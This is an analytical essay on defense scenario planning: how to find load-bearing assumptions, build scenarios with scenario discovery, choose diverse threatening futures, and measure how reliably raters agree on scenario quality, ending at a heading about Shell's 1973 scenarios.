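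An assumption here is any assertion about the future that underlies the plan, whether the planners regard it as a guess or a fact. The researchers deliberately left validity out of the definition because they most wanted to find judgments that an organization had come to treat as facts.

In his 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar calls an assumption "load-bearing" if the plan would have to change significantly without it. The Army assumed that American long-range weapons would be effective, and this assumption was load-bearing because the Army's concept for fighting would have been in serious trouble if they weren't. The Army also expected to fight alongside other nations and spent heavily to prepare for that, but this assumption was not load-bearing because the Army would have operated in the same way alone.

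Planners often leave their load-bearing assumptions unwritten. Dewar and colleagues suggest looking for them in statements that reflect a choice. For example, a planner can ask what would have to be true for "We will stress offensive operations" to be the right choice. "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" is much less useful to examine, because every army wants good soldiers. If the navy in the island example chooses escorts over warehouses, it may be assuming that a blockade would outlast any stockpile.

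The researchers applied the method to a draft Army concept for fighting up to 15 years in the future. They read the documents, interviewed the officers who wrote them, and agreed with those officers on a list of 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and eight implicit. Of the examples they published, the researchers thought only the implicit ones were arguably important. A reviewer who compares scenarios only with the assumptions printed in a strategy may therefore be checking the least important ones.

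The method also needs a plan that contains hard choices. The researchers tried it on an early version of the Army's equipment plan, a ranked list of everything the Army would want if money were unlimited. They found only very general assumptions, because the list covered almost anything that could happen. They concluded that the plan was ready for the method only after officials had cut it to fit a budget. Scenario writers who work from a wish list will have the same trouble, because a scenario cannot test choices the user has not made.

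### Which assumptions could fail

An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could make it false within the period the plan covers. To find such events, Dewar and colleagues surveyed experts at RAND, almost half of them active-duty officers, in a way that discouraged them from extending current trends. Each expert imagined waking up after 30 years asleep, knowing only that there had been no major nuclear war. They could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing the Army's missions and way of fighting. The experts asked about things they thought might have changed, so their questions amounted to a list of possible changes.

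Sixteen experts began the survey and 14 finished all three rounds, in which they saw one another's questions and revised their own. The group was small and everyone in it worked at the same institution, so the list probably had that institution's blind spots. The researchers then compared the experts' questions with the 23 assumptions and carried four pairs forward.

| Assumption in the Army's concept | Change that could break it |
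|---|---|
| The Army will keep a primary role in maintaining global stability | The United States stops acting as the world's policeman, perhaps because the United Nations takes over |
| The United States will have at least rough parity in surveillance, long-range weapons and mobility | A competing military superpower emerges |
| The concept will cover most of what the Army does | The Army takes on more missions at home, such as responding to environmental threats |
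| American long-range weapons will be effective | Breakthroughs in weapons, propulsion and transport |

Each broken assumption became the starting point for a scenario. Dewar argues that scenarios built this way are "automatically relevant," while outside consultants' scenarios are often hard to connect to the organization's planning problems. He is mostly right, though the scenarios are relevant only to the plan the analysts started with.

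An Army workshop spent three days on the four scenarios. In the one where the United Nations had taken over peacekeeping, participants redesigned the Army around a combat force of three to five divisions, a large reserve for domestic assistance and training, and an active-duty group to train the National Guard and Reserves. They also decided they preferred that world to their own. This is a good sign that the scenario was challenging, because officers reconsidered what they wanted as well as what they expected.

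Building one scenario for each broken assumption leaves out cases where several assumptions fail together. Four assumptions can fail, alone or together, in 15 ways (2⁴ − 1), and Dewar and colleagues recommend ignoring the joint failures unless someone can show that a particular one deserves special attention. That keeps the work manageable, but it is risky in defense because an enemy can choose when to act. If the navy assumes that the port will stay open and that half its ships won't be fighting elsewhere, the neighbor has a reason to close the port while those ships are away.

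### Signposts, shaping and hedging

Dewar and colleagues tie signposts to particular assumptions and prefer ones that are unambiguous and hard to fake. New weapons make fairly good signposts because a country usually demonstrates a technology before fielding it, and the usual delay gives a rough schedule. Signposts for the United Nations scenario were much harder to find. One United Nations peacekeeping mission in place of an American one would not prove that the United Nations had taken over, and neither would seven in a row. Workshop participants could not find a single event that would settle the question, so planners would have had to weigh the missions that fit the scenario against those that didn't.

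In the island example, the first customs inspections would be a weak signpost because the neighbor might be looking for smugglers. A jump in insurance rates is somewhat better, since insurers have money at stake. Dewar and colleagues also advise planners to name a suitable agency to watch for each signpost. For insurance rates, that might be the transport ministry rather than the navy.

Shaping and hedging are easy to confuse. Dewar illustrates the difference with a dinner date that depends on an unreliable car. Taking the car to a mechanic is a shaping action, and joining an auto club that can rescue you on the road is a hedging action. The island's ally could shape events by guaranteeing insurers against losses, so they have less reason to cancel cover. It could hedge by signing charter contracts for ships whose crews are willing to sail anyway.

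Planners can't take every action at once, so Dewar and colleagues offer a test based on warning time. An action can wait if signposts will give enough warning to complete it before the assumption fails, or if it would work quickly enough when taken after the failure. Otherwise, leaders should consider starting now. Suppose insurance rates would give the navy three months' warning. Chartering merchant ships takes two months, so it can wait for the signpost. An escort takes five years to build, so the navy has to decide on escorts without waiting for the signpost.

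Hedging can also undermine shaping. Someone who meets a wild animal should stand still and look fierce, because backing away to get a head start may provoke an attack. If the navy moved its escorts to a port out of range of the neighbor's missiles, the neighbor might conclude that the navy did not intend to fight. Dewar and colleagues say that planners may sometimes have to prepare hedges secretly, or wait to hedge until the shaping actions are clearly failing.

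The evidence that the method works comes mostly from its developers. Dewar and colleagues concede that a planning method's worth can't be proved in the short term, and they propose judging it by whether planners find it useful. Planners' opinions would be only testimony, but Dewar's book also describes two more specific cases. In one, from late 2000, his team told a manufacturing company's head of planning that its plans appeared to assume the economic boom would continue. The planner was surprised and agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished doing so. The case therefore shows a change in the planner's beliefs but not in the company's decisions.

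The second case is stronger. A 1987 analysis found that a proposed military doctrine depended on the United States keeping its lead in long-range weapons. According to Dewar, this finding led the doctrine's writers to address the importance of that lead explicitly. Anyone could check this by comparing the drafts, but the change was in the doctrine's wording and not necessarily in what the military bought.

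### Why sets cluster around the official view

Scenario writers tend to stay close to what their institution already believes. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), a review of research on scenarios, describes an examination of 20 scenario studies of American national security. A US government commission published the examination in 1999, alongside a report that warned of terrorism on the scale of the September 11 attacks. All 20 studies tended to extrapolate the concerns of their day and rarely considered anything that could produce a startling result.

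Some of the clustering comes from the methods. Planners who extend current trends get futures that are easy to believe and to connect to the present, and RAND developed Assumption-Based Planning because the Army's trend-based method had this shortcoming. Workshops often pick the two drivers that seem most important and uncertain, cross them in a grid, and write a scenario for each of the four cells, which has a similar effect. If the island's planners chose the neighbor's policy and the health of the alliance, none of the four scenarios would be about an earthquake. The European Environment Agency cites an argument by Postma and Liebl that this approach tends to exclude surprising developments as inconsistent or logically impossible. A consistency check can thus make a set less challenging if participants mistake unfamiliar developments for contradictory ones.

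Institutions also discourage planners from challenging assumptions. A higher headquarters may direct its planners to assume something, for example that NATO will still exist in 15 years. Other assumptions go unmentioned because questioning them is awkward. The draft Army concept took for granted that a separate Army would still exist in 15 years, which Dewar and colleagues classify as a suppressed assumption. An Army officer has little reason to write a scenario in which Congress merges the Army with another service, and the services generally have reasons to avoid analysis that threatens their programs. In the 1920s, the Army bureaucracy clamped down on the study of tank warfare, and the work survived only because some officers were politically skillful.

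Planners can also remove the challenge to assumptions when they have too many scenarios and delete the least likely. For decades the Army assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. That assumption could have failed because Europe was overrun, because the Europeans asked the Army to leave, because American voters wanted the troops home or because the Soviet threat disappeared. Dewar and colleagues note that planners would not have picked the last of these as the most plausible, yet it was the one that happened. They advise against cutting the list early and want leaders to approve any cut. Approval makes leaders responsible for the omission, though they may be the people who most want it.

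Analysts can measure clustering once they have described each scenario by the same drivers. In *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces*, Carlsen, Eriksson and Dreborg developed a way to build sets of scenarios that differ as much as possible. They applied it to the emissions storylines of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and found that the storylines could have been more diverse. A low diversity score is a good reason to suspect that the writers stayed near one expected future, but even a high score does not show that a set is challenging, because very different scenarios may all be consistent with the user's favorite assumption.

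### Scenario discovery

Analysts can search for the futures in which a plan fails, instead of writing scenarios and then asking whether they are relevant. Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert developed this approach, called scenario discovery, at RAND. *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant 2009) describes it as using algorithms to identify sets of plausible conditions that may lead to unacceptable results, so that decision makers can hedge against them.

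Suppose the navy wants to test a plan to buy 12 escorts. Analysts build a model that calculates how much cargo reaches the island from inputs such as the length of the blockade, the number of available escorts, the share of merchant ships that stay away and the range of the neighbor's missiles. They choose a range for each input, draw 1,000 combinations from those ranges and run the model on each. They also define failure, for example as the island receiving less than half its normal supplies for more than a month. By that definition, the plan fails in 200 of the 1,000 runs.

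A list of 200 failures is not much use to a minister, so the analysts look for a simple description that fits most of the failures and few of the successes. A common algorithm starts with all 1,000 runs and removes a thin slice from one end of one input's range, such as the runs with the shortest blockades. It picks the slice whose removal most increases the share of failures among the remaining runs, then repeats this with whichever input helps most. Suppose that after several rounds the description is "the blockade lasts more than six months and fewer than five escorts are free," and that 150 runs fit it, of which 120 are failures.

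Two measures show how good the description is.

- Coverage is the share of all failures that the description includes. Here it is 120 / 200 = 60 percent.
- Density is the share of the runs fitting the description that are failures. Here it is 120 / 150 = 80 percent.

The density is four times the 20 percent failure rate among all the runs, so failure is much more common under the conditions described. But 80 failures remain among the other 850 runs, a rate of about 9 percent. The navy can still fail when the blockade is short or enough escorts are free, so the analysts should search the remaining runs for a second description.

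Raising coverage usually lowers density. A looser description, such as "the blockade lasts more than four months and fewer than seven escorts are free," might fit 300 runs, of which 170 are failures. Coverage rises to 85 percent, and density falls to 57 percent. The navy may prefer the looser description for warning, because it misses fewer failures, and the stricter one for deciding whether to pay for a particular remedy.

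A description must also be simple enough for people to use. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for an analysis program, follows Bryant and Lempert's original work with 882 runs, 89 of them cases of interest. One description in the tutorial has a density of 100 percent, but it covers only 45 of the 89 cases and limits six inputs. A minister would struggle to picture a future with six simultaneous conditions, and an analyst would struggle to write a signpost for each. Extra conditions may also fit chance patterns in these particular runs, so analysts should check the description against a fresh sample.

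These percentages are not probabilities of real events, because they depend on the ranges the analysts chose. The analysts could raise the 20 percent failure rate by including longer blockades. To estimate how likely the plan is to fail, they would need to assign probabilities to the inputs, a step that scenario discovery lets them postpone.

The method makes a scenario relevant to the plan almost by definition, but it does not guarantee that the scenario will challenge assumptions. Admirals already know that long blockades and too few escorts are problems. They might learn more if the plan's failures turned out to depend on the share of merchant ships that stay away and hardly at all on the neighbor's missiles. The description also does not explain how its conditions arise, so someone still has to write a plausible story about why the blockade lasts seven months and where the other escorts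 have gone.

### Choosing a few threatening and different futures

If the analysts pick four futures at random from the 200 failures, they may get four versions of the same long blockade. But if they pick the four most different futures from all 1,000 runs, the plan may succeed in every one. In *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches*, Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues (2016) present a method for choosing futures that both expose a plan's weaknesses and differ from one another. They applied it to planning climate-resilient infrastructure in the Volta, Orange and Zambezi river basins in Africa, adding the selection criteria one at a time to see how each changed the choice of scenarios.

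Eker and Kwakkel (2018), in *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making*, turn the idea into two steps. They first keep only threatening futures, which they define as those that fall in the worse half of the range on every outcome they care about. From these they choose the small set with the highest diversity score:

D = (1 − w) × (smallest distance between any two futures) + w × (average distance between them)

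The distances are between the futures' outcomes, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the analyst sets the weight w between 0 and 1.

The formula needs the smallest distance as well as the average because two sets can have the same average even when one contains near-duplicates. Suppose five threatening futures differ only in how much cargo the island loses, with rescaled values of 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1, and the navy wants three of them. The set 0, 0.5 and 1 has distances of 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which average 0.67. The set 0, 0.1 and 1 has distances of 0.1, 0.9 and 1, which also average 0.67. With w at 0.5, the first set scores 0.58 and the second scores 0.38, because the second set's smallest distance is only 0.1.

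Eker and Kwakkel also explain why choosing scenarios by threat alone can mislead. Different plans fail in different futures, so a set made from one plan's failures may overlook an option that would have done well across a wider range of futures. They tested their method on the lake problem, a standard hypothetical exercise in which a town decides how much pollution to release each year. Searching for policies under several selected futures produced more robust policies than searching under a single reference future. This supports using several futures, but the model is small and its analysts know every input that matters, which a defense ministry does not.

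### How the choice of scenarios can decide the answer

Suppose the ministry has three options left for the island. Option A is a large escort fleet, option C is a large stockpile of food and fuel on the island, and option B is a smaller fleet with a smaller stockpile. There are three scenarios: the neighbor inspects ships for two years, missiles close the port, or an earthquake wrecks it. The first number in each cell below is the loss in billions of dollars, including the price of the option and the damage that still occurs.

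The number in parentheses is the regret, which is how much more the option loses than the best option for that scenario. In the inspection scenario, for example, the best option is A, with a loss of 2. Option C loses 9, so its regret is 7.

| Option | 1. Inspections | 2. Missiles | 3. Earthquake | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Escorts | 2 (0) | 8 (7) | 3 (0) | 7 |
| B. Some of each | 4 (2) | 4 (3) | 4 (1) | 3 |
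| C. Stockpile | 9 (7) | 1 (0) | 6 (3) | 7 |

A ministry that wants to avoid a bad mistake without assigning probabilities can choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is B, whose largest regret is 3. B is not the best choice in any scenario, but it is always close to the best.

Without the missile scenario, Option A has the smallest loss in both remaining scenarios, so it wins under any sensible rule, even though nothing about the escorts has changed. Whoever excluded that scenario as too implausible also decided, perhaps without noticing, that the ministry should buy the large fleet. The two-scenario set could still pass every check of plausibility and consistency.

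Repeating a scenario can also change the answer if the ministry averages the losses. With the three original scenarios, B has the lowest average loss, at 4.0, against 4.3 for A. If the writers split the inspection scenario into two versions with the same losses, A's average falls to 3.75 and becomes the lowest. Duplicates do not change the largest regret, which makes that rule useful when a set clusters around the official view, but a single extreme scenario can determine the result.

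As with the eight extra escorts, choosing without probabilities still implies a judgment about likelihood. Suppose the ministry cares only about expected loss and thinks inspections and an earthquake are equally likely. Then A is best if the chance of the missile scenario is below about 27 percent, B is best between about 27 and 54 percent, and C is best above that. A ministry that is sure the chance is only 5 percent but still picks B accepts a higher expected loss to avoid the worst regret. That may be reasonable, but the ministers ought to know they are doing it.

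Frightening scenarios may be irrelevant to the choice. If the writers added a nuclear war in which every option loses 50, the regret in that scenario would be 0 for all three, and the ranking would stay the same. A reviewer can test decision relevance by estimating, even roughly, how each option would do in each scenario and checking whether their order ever changes. If one option wins in every scenario, either it is the best choice or the set leaves out futures in which it would fail.

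It is less clear how often this happens in practice. *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2020) used the lake problem to compare how the same pollution plans score under different sets of scenarios. The scores changed a lot, but the ranking of the plans changed relatively little, so any of the sets would have led to similar decisions. The choice of scenarios did matter in an airport planning case that the paper cites. A fixed plan beat an adaptable one when the scenarios covered a narrow range of future demand, but lost to it when they covered a wide range.

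*Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource interventions to climate change scenarios* reports that different groups of climate scenarios lead to importantly different solutions for managing reservoirs in Tanzania's Rufiji River basin. This is compatible with the lake result, because a change of scenarios preserves the ranking of options when it affects them all in a similar way, but can reverse it when the options have different strengths. Defense options often do, since ships and stockpiles protect against different dangers. The lake result therefore gives a ministry little reassurance, and it should test its own options by removing one scenario at a time.

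### Futures the model leaves out

Scenario discovery can only find failures that the model can produce. If the analysts leave out earthquakes, none of their 1,000 runs will contain one, and the number of runs may make the navy more confident than it should be. Abdelwahed and colleagues ran into this problem in their Panama Canal trial. The European Environment Agency describes a comparison of 22 scenario studies, eleven of which included sudden breaks with the past. Only one of those eleven used a formal process rather than an intuitive one, and none of the studies that relied on models included any surprises. The comparison is small and dates from 2005, but modelers still have to specify what can happen, which explains the result.

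Planners can reduce the problem by starting from the broken assumption and leaving its cause open. Dewar and colleagues use the example of an Army that spends most of its time cleaning up environmental disasters. The planners don't need to know how a nuclear accident would start, only that one is plausible and could require the Army's help. Similarly, the navy can ask what it would do if the port closed for any reason. A way to land cargo without a port would help whether the cause was missiles, an earthquake or something nobody has listed.

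Dewar and colleagues think that finding a plan's assumptions takes people who know the organization, but that outsiders may be almost better at suggesting what could change. Dewar also recommends showing outsiders a list of the plan's assumptions, with a note that these are all the load-bearing ones the planners could think of. Readers tend to add something that seems obvious to them, and some of the most critical assumptions turn up this way.

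These remedies still depend on somebody noticing the assumption, and Dewar admits that planners can't hope to identify every way a plan could fail. Starting from an existing plan also directs attention to that plan's weaknesses and away from alternatives. Analysts who study only the escort plan may recommend better escorts and never consider a stockpile. Eker and Kwakkel's warning about using one policy's failures applies here, so the navy should look for futures in which each serious option would fail, including the options it doesn't favor.

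### Scenarios that users reject

A scenario can contradict a load-bearing assumption and still have no effect because its users dismiss it, as Ridgway's colleagues did with the Pearl Harbor scenario. The European Environment Agency cites research suggesting that managers may reject scenarios that identify threats with no viable response. Rejecting a scenario is reasonable if no option would make a difference, because the scenario then fails the test of decision relevance. But managers may say there is no response when they mean there is none within the current plan or budget.

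Writers can make users less likely to reject a scenario by changing one assumption at a time and keeping the rest of the world familiar, as Assumption-Based Planning does. They can also present the scenario with an action the user could take in response. Wright and colleagues recommend challenging people's thinking in a non-threatening setting and formally appointing a devil's advocate. An officer in that role can attack the plan without seeming disloyal. For assumptions too sensitive to discuss openly, such as the Army's continued existence, Dewar and colleagues suggest an occasional private review.

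These measures may get a scenario heard without changing anyone's beliefs, and experiments on whether scenarios reduce bias have had mixed results. Writers may also soften a scenario until nobody objects to it. If they keep only the threats that have convenient remedies, a minister may never learn about the others. A reviewer can look for this by comparing the first list of scenarios with the published set and asking who removed each missing one and why. In the island example, the reviewer would find that someone had removed the missile scenario, and could check whether that person already wanted the large escort fleet.

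## How reliably people can rate scenario quality

Two reviewers can apply the same criteria to the same scenario and reach different verdicts. For example, one might find a neighboring country's blockade of an island plausible because that country already harasses fishing boats, while the other finds it implausible because the country depends on trade. A ministry that wants to compare scenario sets, or to remove poor scenarios before a war game, needs to know how much scores depend on the reviewer rather than the scenario.

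### Items, scales and anchors

To measure a criterion, designers break it into narrow questions, called items. They give each item a scale, such as 1 to 5, and write anchors, which are short descriptions of what earns each score. Several raters then score the same scenarios independently, and the designers check how closely the scores match.

A badly worded item can make raters disagree. *Development and validation of Simulation Scenario Quality Instrument (SSQI)* presents a tool for rating medical training scenarios that use simulated patients, with each item scored 2, 1 or 0. One item asks both whether the scenario states the debriefing site and whether that site is appropriate. If the scenario names an unsuitable site, one rater might score the item 1 and another 0, and neither would be wrong. Splitting the item in two would solve the problem.

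Clear anchors help even more. *Using Scenarios to Forecast Outcomes of a Refugee Crisis* (Wicke, Dhami and colleagues, 2019) gives three-level anchors for five criteria. These are the three below, completeness, and "order effects," or whether the scenario follows up the consequences of its own outcomes.

| Criterion | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context (relevance) | Refers to three or more contexts, such as politics, economics and security | Refers to two | Refers to one or none |
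| Plausibility | Links specific drivers clearly to specific outcomes and to the assumptions behind them | Makes these links vaguely | Makes no link between drivers and outcomes |
| Coherence (consistency) | Contains no contradiction | Contains one | Contains more than one |

Anchors like these make agreement easier, but they also change what the score measures. Suppose a scenario assumes that the neighbor's president always obeys his astrologer, and says that the neighbor will give up its claim to the island because she advises it. The scenario states its driver, outcome and assumption explicitly, so it could score high on plausibility. A scenario that mentions politics, economics and security scores high on context even if it bears on no decision. Raters may agree almost perfectly on scores that don't measure what a defense planner means by plausibility or relevance.

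Leaving "plausible" undefined is no better, because raters then fall back on its everyday meaning. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (2025) reports that participants understood "probable" and "plausible" in much the same way. Without a definition, raters may therefore mark down unlikely scenarios, including those that planners write to stretch their thinking.

### Ratings of student scenarios

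Wicke and colleagues tried their criteria on scenarios by 40 final-year students at a Turkish university. After a short tutorial in brainstorming, the students had to imagine that Turkey had banned all Syrian refugees from entering and write down what might follow within six months. They wrote in English, which was not their native language. Each student wrote three to six scenarios, 135 in total.

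On each criterion, more than half the scenarios scored high: 51.9 percent on plausibility, 56 percent on completeness, 60 percent on context, 61.9 percent on order effects and 98.5 percent on coherence. No scenario scored low on coherence. The researchers found no sign that students who wrote more scenarios wrote worse ones, as measured by plausibility, context and order effects. They could not calculate a correlation for completeness or coherence because the students' typical scores hardly varied.

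Undergraduates may contradict themselves more often than coders notice. The coherence anchor covers statements that clash with each other, but a coder reading for the flow of the argument would probably miss a contradiction that takes arithmetic to find, such as escort ships that sail before anyone could have built them.

A second study by members of the same group used the cone of plausibility, a technique taught to intelligence analysts. The analyst lists the drivers of an issue, states an assumption about how each will develop, and writes a baseline scenario from those assumptions. Changing the assumptions then gives better, worse and stranger futures. In a set of slides, Dhami and Önkal illustrate the technique by asking what would happen by 2020 if Britain left the European Union. In their baseline, trade with the EU costs more and trade elsewhere improves, so the economy weakens a little.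 In their "wildcard" scenario, Scotland leaves the United Kingdom and takes its oil with it.

Dhami, Wicke and Önkal (2022), in *Scenario generation and scenario quality using the cone of plausibility*, trained participants in this technique and gave them the same question about refugees. The participants wrote three scenarios on average, amounting to a baseline, a best case and a worst case. The scenarios were again significantly more likely to score high on coherence than on the other four criteria, and quality did not differ by scenario type.

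The scenarios people wrote first were more likely to score high on context and order effects. The writers may have tired. They may also have described the political background once and seen no need to repeat it, in which case their later scenarios lost points for being part of a set. Anyone who rates scenarios one by one should check whether the later ones rely on background given earlier before calling them worse.

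Önkal and Dhami (2025), in *Measuring the Quality of Scenarios Generated using the Simple Scenarios Technique*, applied the same criteria to another method common in defense and security work, in which analysts draw a grid of drivers against scenarios and mark each cell with pluses or minuses. They delete or reword any driver that has the same mark in every scenario, because it does not help tell the scenarios apart. Designers of rating instruments could likewise delete or reword items that get the same rating for every scenario. Based on these results, the coherence item would be the first to need rewording.

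### Criteria that dropped out

Dhami and Önkal's slides describe an earlier version of the instrument, from before the coding began, with nine criteria for each scenario that came from four people who train analysts in defense and security. Dhami and Önkal planned to have two trained raters independently score every scenario on five-point scales, and to score the range of each person's set on a three-point scale from "all very similar" to "all very different."

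The published criteria no longer include range, whether a scenario identifies turning points where a decision could change events, or whether it separates expected outcomes from unexpected ones. These are serious losses for a defense ministry, since turning points came closest to decision relevance on the original list, and unexpected outcomes came closest to challenge. Wicke and colleagues say they kept only variables their coders could code consistently, which may be why these were dropped. If so, the instrument measures the qualities people find easy to agree on, which may not be the ones a ministry most needs.

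### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of scenarios to which two raters give the same score. This flatters the raters, because they would sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree on average if each kept their own totals of "yes" and "no" but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

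In an invented example, two reviewers judge whether each of 40 scenarios is plausible.

| | Reviewer B: plausible | Reviewer B: not plausible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A: plausible** | 22 | 2 | 24 |
| **Reviewer A: not plausible** | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| **Total** | 28 | 12 | 40 |

The reviewers agree on 22 + 10 = 32 of the 40 scenarios, so p₀ is 0.80. Reviewer A rates 60 percent of the scenarios "plausible" and Reviewer B rates 70 percent "plausible", so by chance they would agree on "plausible" 0.6 × 0.7 = 42 percent of the time and on "not plausible" 0.4 × 0.3 = 12 percent of the time. That makes pₑ 0.54, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.57. Their agreement is a little over halfway from chance to perfect, which is weaker than the 80 percent figure suggests.

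Real raters show the same gap between percent agreement and kappa. *Do cognitive aids reduce error rates in resuscitation team performance?*, an Australian trial of emergency medicine protocols, had raters score teams in simulated emergencies. One pair agreed 83.4 percent of the time with a kappa of 0.564, and another agreed 96.7 percent of the time with a kappa of 0.667.

Kappa can be low even when reviewers almost always agree, if nearly every case gets the same score, as with the students' coherence. Suppose two reviewers check 40 scenarios for contradictions. Both pass 37 of them, Reviewer A flags two of the others, and Reviewer B flags the remaining one. They agree 92.5 percent of the time, but reviewers who pass scenarios at these rates would agree 92.75 percent of the time by chance, so kappa is about −0.03. The 40 scenarios gave the reviewers almost no opportunity to show that they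 can recognize a contradiction, since they never flagged the same one, so the low kappa does not prove that they are careless.

The designers can fix this by giving raters scenarios of varying quality, including some with planted faults such as the escorts that nobody could build in time. The designers can then see whether raters find the faults and whether they agree with one another.

Plain kappa also treats a 4 against a 5 as the same size of disagreement as a 1 against a 5. For numerical scales, researchers often use a weighted kappa or the intraclass correlation, which compares how much scores differ between scenarios with how much they differ between raters. Both need many cases. The first pair of raters in the Australian trial scored 16 simulations and had an intraclass correlation of 0.716, with an interval from 0.369 to 0.890, which runs from poor to excellent agreement. A defense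 set of four scenarios cannot show by itself whether its raters are reliable, so designers have to test an instrument on a larger pool before anyone uses it on the set.

### The Scenario Quality Assessment Method

Curnin, Brooks and Brooks (2025), in *The Scenario Quality Assessment Method*, assembled a framework of criteria from the literature on futures and foresight and turned it into a method for scoring crisis management scenarios. They had scholars and practitioners try the method to see how reliably different raters agreed before using it on the data of a larger research project. Scholars who have read the same articles may share an idea of what a good scenario looks like, so agreement between scholars and practitioners is better evidence that the method is clearly worded than agreement among scholars alone.

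Unlike the five-criteria instrument, the method includes creativity, because Curnin and colleagues think a good scenario takes creativity as well as critical thinking. This brings the method closer to assessing challenge. Creativity is also hard to rate reliably, because a rater can point to a contradiction on the page but judges creativity against every other scenario they have read. Raters could agree on the total score while disagreeing on creativity, so a ministry should check agreement on each criterion separately.

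Curnin and colleagues also offer the method to practitioners for checking their own scenarios, which differs from how they tested it. An officer who spent three months writing a scenario has reasons to score it generously. Before trusting writers' scores of their own scenarios, the ministry would have to compare them with outsiders' scores of the same scenarios.

Taking criteria from the literature has a weakness too, because a criterion's popularity reflects what authors are used to asking for. Wicke and colleagues cite a review of 15 studies in which plausibility was the most popular criterion, followed by consistency, relevance, creativity, completeness, transparency and importance. Bradfield (2012), in *Scenario success criteria*, found that much of the writing on scenarios comes from practitioners and rests on anecdote, with few empirical studies to confirm the benefits they claim.

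Experts who accept the same criteria may also disagree about how to score them. For *Development of a Simulation Scenario Evaluation Tool*, medical simulation experts reviewed a proposed instrument with six components. Their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.44 to 1.0 on including the components, but from 0 to 0.49 on the scale and anchors. After revisions, the experts agreed significantly on every item but one. None of those who answered the first survey had ever used a tool to evaluate a written scenario.

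Few studies report how well raters agree on actual scenarios. Wicke and colleagues tested and retested their coders but give no kappa. A retest can show that a coder is consistent without showing that another coder would give the same score. The raters in Uuk and colleagues' work on loss of control reached fair agreement beyond chance, but they were judging studies used as evidence for a scenario rather than the scenario itself.

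### Validation by interview

Asking a few experienced people what they think is cheaper. Frattini, Feldt and Lenberg (2026) did this in *Software-Engineering-as-an-Artifact* for two linked scenarios about software. In the first, AI agents build and update programs directly from customers' requests, while human engineers maintain the system that does the building. In the second, that system is built into each program, which then rewrites itself.

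They interviewed four managers for 40 to 60 minutes each. The managers worked in financial technology, medical technology, the car industry and telecommunications, and each had 12 to 20 years' experience. They scored the scenarios from 1 to 5 on plausibility, consistency, usefulness, challenge, difference from current practice and desirability. Plausibility received three 5s and one 2, and consistency received three 5s and one 4.

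The first two managers gave the same score on only two of the six criteria. Frattini and colleagues publish the scores without an agreement statistic, which is reasonable because one based on four people and two closely related scenarios would mean very little.

The managers' reasons are more informative than their ratings. The one who doubted the scenario's plausibility thought that some engineering knowledge cannot be written down, so no AI agent could learn it from documents. The scenario depends on agents being able to do this, and the researchers now plan to test that assumption with a prototype. Two other managers thought the first scenario was barely new, because parts of their industry already work that way, and gave it 3 and 2 for challenge. The fourth gave it 5.

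Those scores for challenge aren't necessarily errors, because the managers work in different industries and start from different assumptions. A defense ministry can get a more reliable score by asking raters "Which assumption in the fleet plan does this contradict?" instead of "Is this challenging?" and giving them all the same written list of assumptions.

Frattini and colleagues acknowledge that the managers they interviewed could report only impressions, because nobody can yet observe the future in question. A high plausibility score shows that the managers did not dismiss the scenario, not that it is likely. Three of the four have jobs devoted to AI, and none could speak for the engineers whose work might disappear. The researcher who presented the scenarios also collected the scores, which may have made the managers more polite. The researchers added qualifications to the first scenario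 after the interviews, so the managers never rated its published version.

### Whether high scores predict anything

None of these studies tested whether officials use high-scoring scenarios more, or make better decisions with them. An instrument could pass every test of rater agreement and still measure something that doesn't affect decisions.

Wicke and colleagues had the data to test whether better scenarios contained more accurate forecasts, but they examined only whether accuracy varied with the number and kind of forecasts. They had quality scores for every scenario, and they checked 176 forecasts from the students' first scenarios. Turkey changed its policy a few weeks after the students wrote, so the researchers could compare the forecasts with events over the next six months, and they found 44 percent accurate. Comparing scenario quality with accuracy would still have tested only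 forecasting, and 78 percent of the forecasts were general statements, some of which would be hard to get wrong.

Coons (2019), in *Crafting the "Myths of the Future"*, deliberately varied scenario quality to test its effect. She ran workshops, wrote high- and low-quality scenarios, and gave readers a questionnaire designed for films, games and virtual reality. It asks how absorbed people feel, how much they enjoy the experience, how natural it seems and whether it leaves them uncomfortable. Scenario quality and workshop participation each had a statistically significant effect on the answers. But the groups were not equivalent at the start, and she did not measure decisions. An absorbing story may also persuade people for bad reasons, as the experiment in Istanbul suggests.

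A ministry could run the missing test with its own planners. Outside raters would score a large pool of scenarios, and the ministry would randomly assign each planning team a high-scoring or low-scoring set. Each team would write down how many escorts it wanted, and why, before and after reading. If the high-scoring sets neither changed teams' choices more than the low-scoring sets did nor raised options the other teams had missed, the ministry would have little reason to care about the scores.

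## What Shell's scenarios changed before the 1973 oil shock

Royal Dutch Shell's scenarios are the most famous evidence that scenarios can change an institution's decisions. In October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, Arab oil producers stopped selling to countries that supported Israel, and the price of crude oil rose from about $2.50 a barrel to $11 within weeks. Polytechnique Insights' *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis* gives the usual account, that Shell was ready because its managers had already thought through such a crisis.

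Singapore's government took up scenario planning in 1991, starting with the Ministry of Defence, according to Shell's anniversary book, *40 Years of Shell Scenarios*. The book quotes Peter Ho, a former head of Singapore's civil service, who calls Shell's handling of the 1973 shock the inspiration.

### The story as Wack told it

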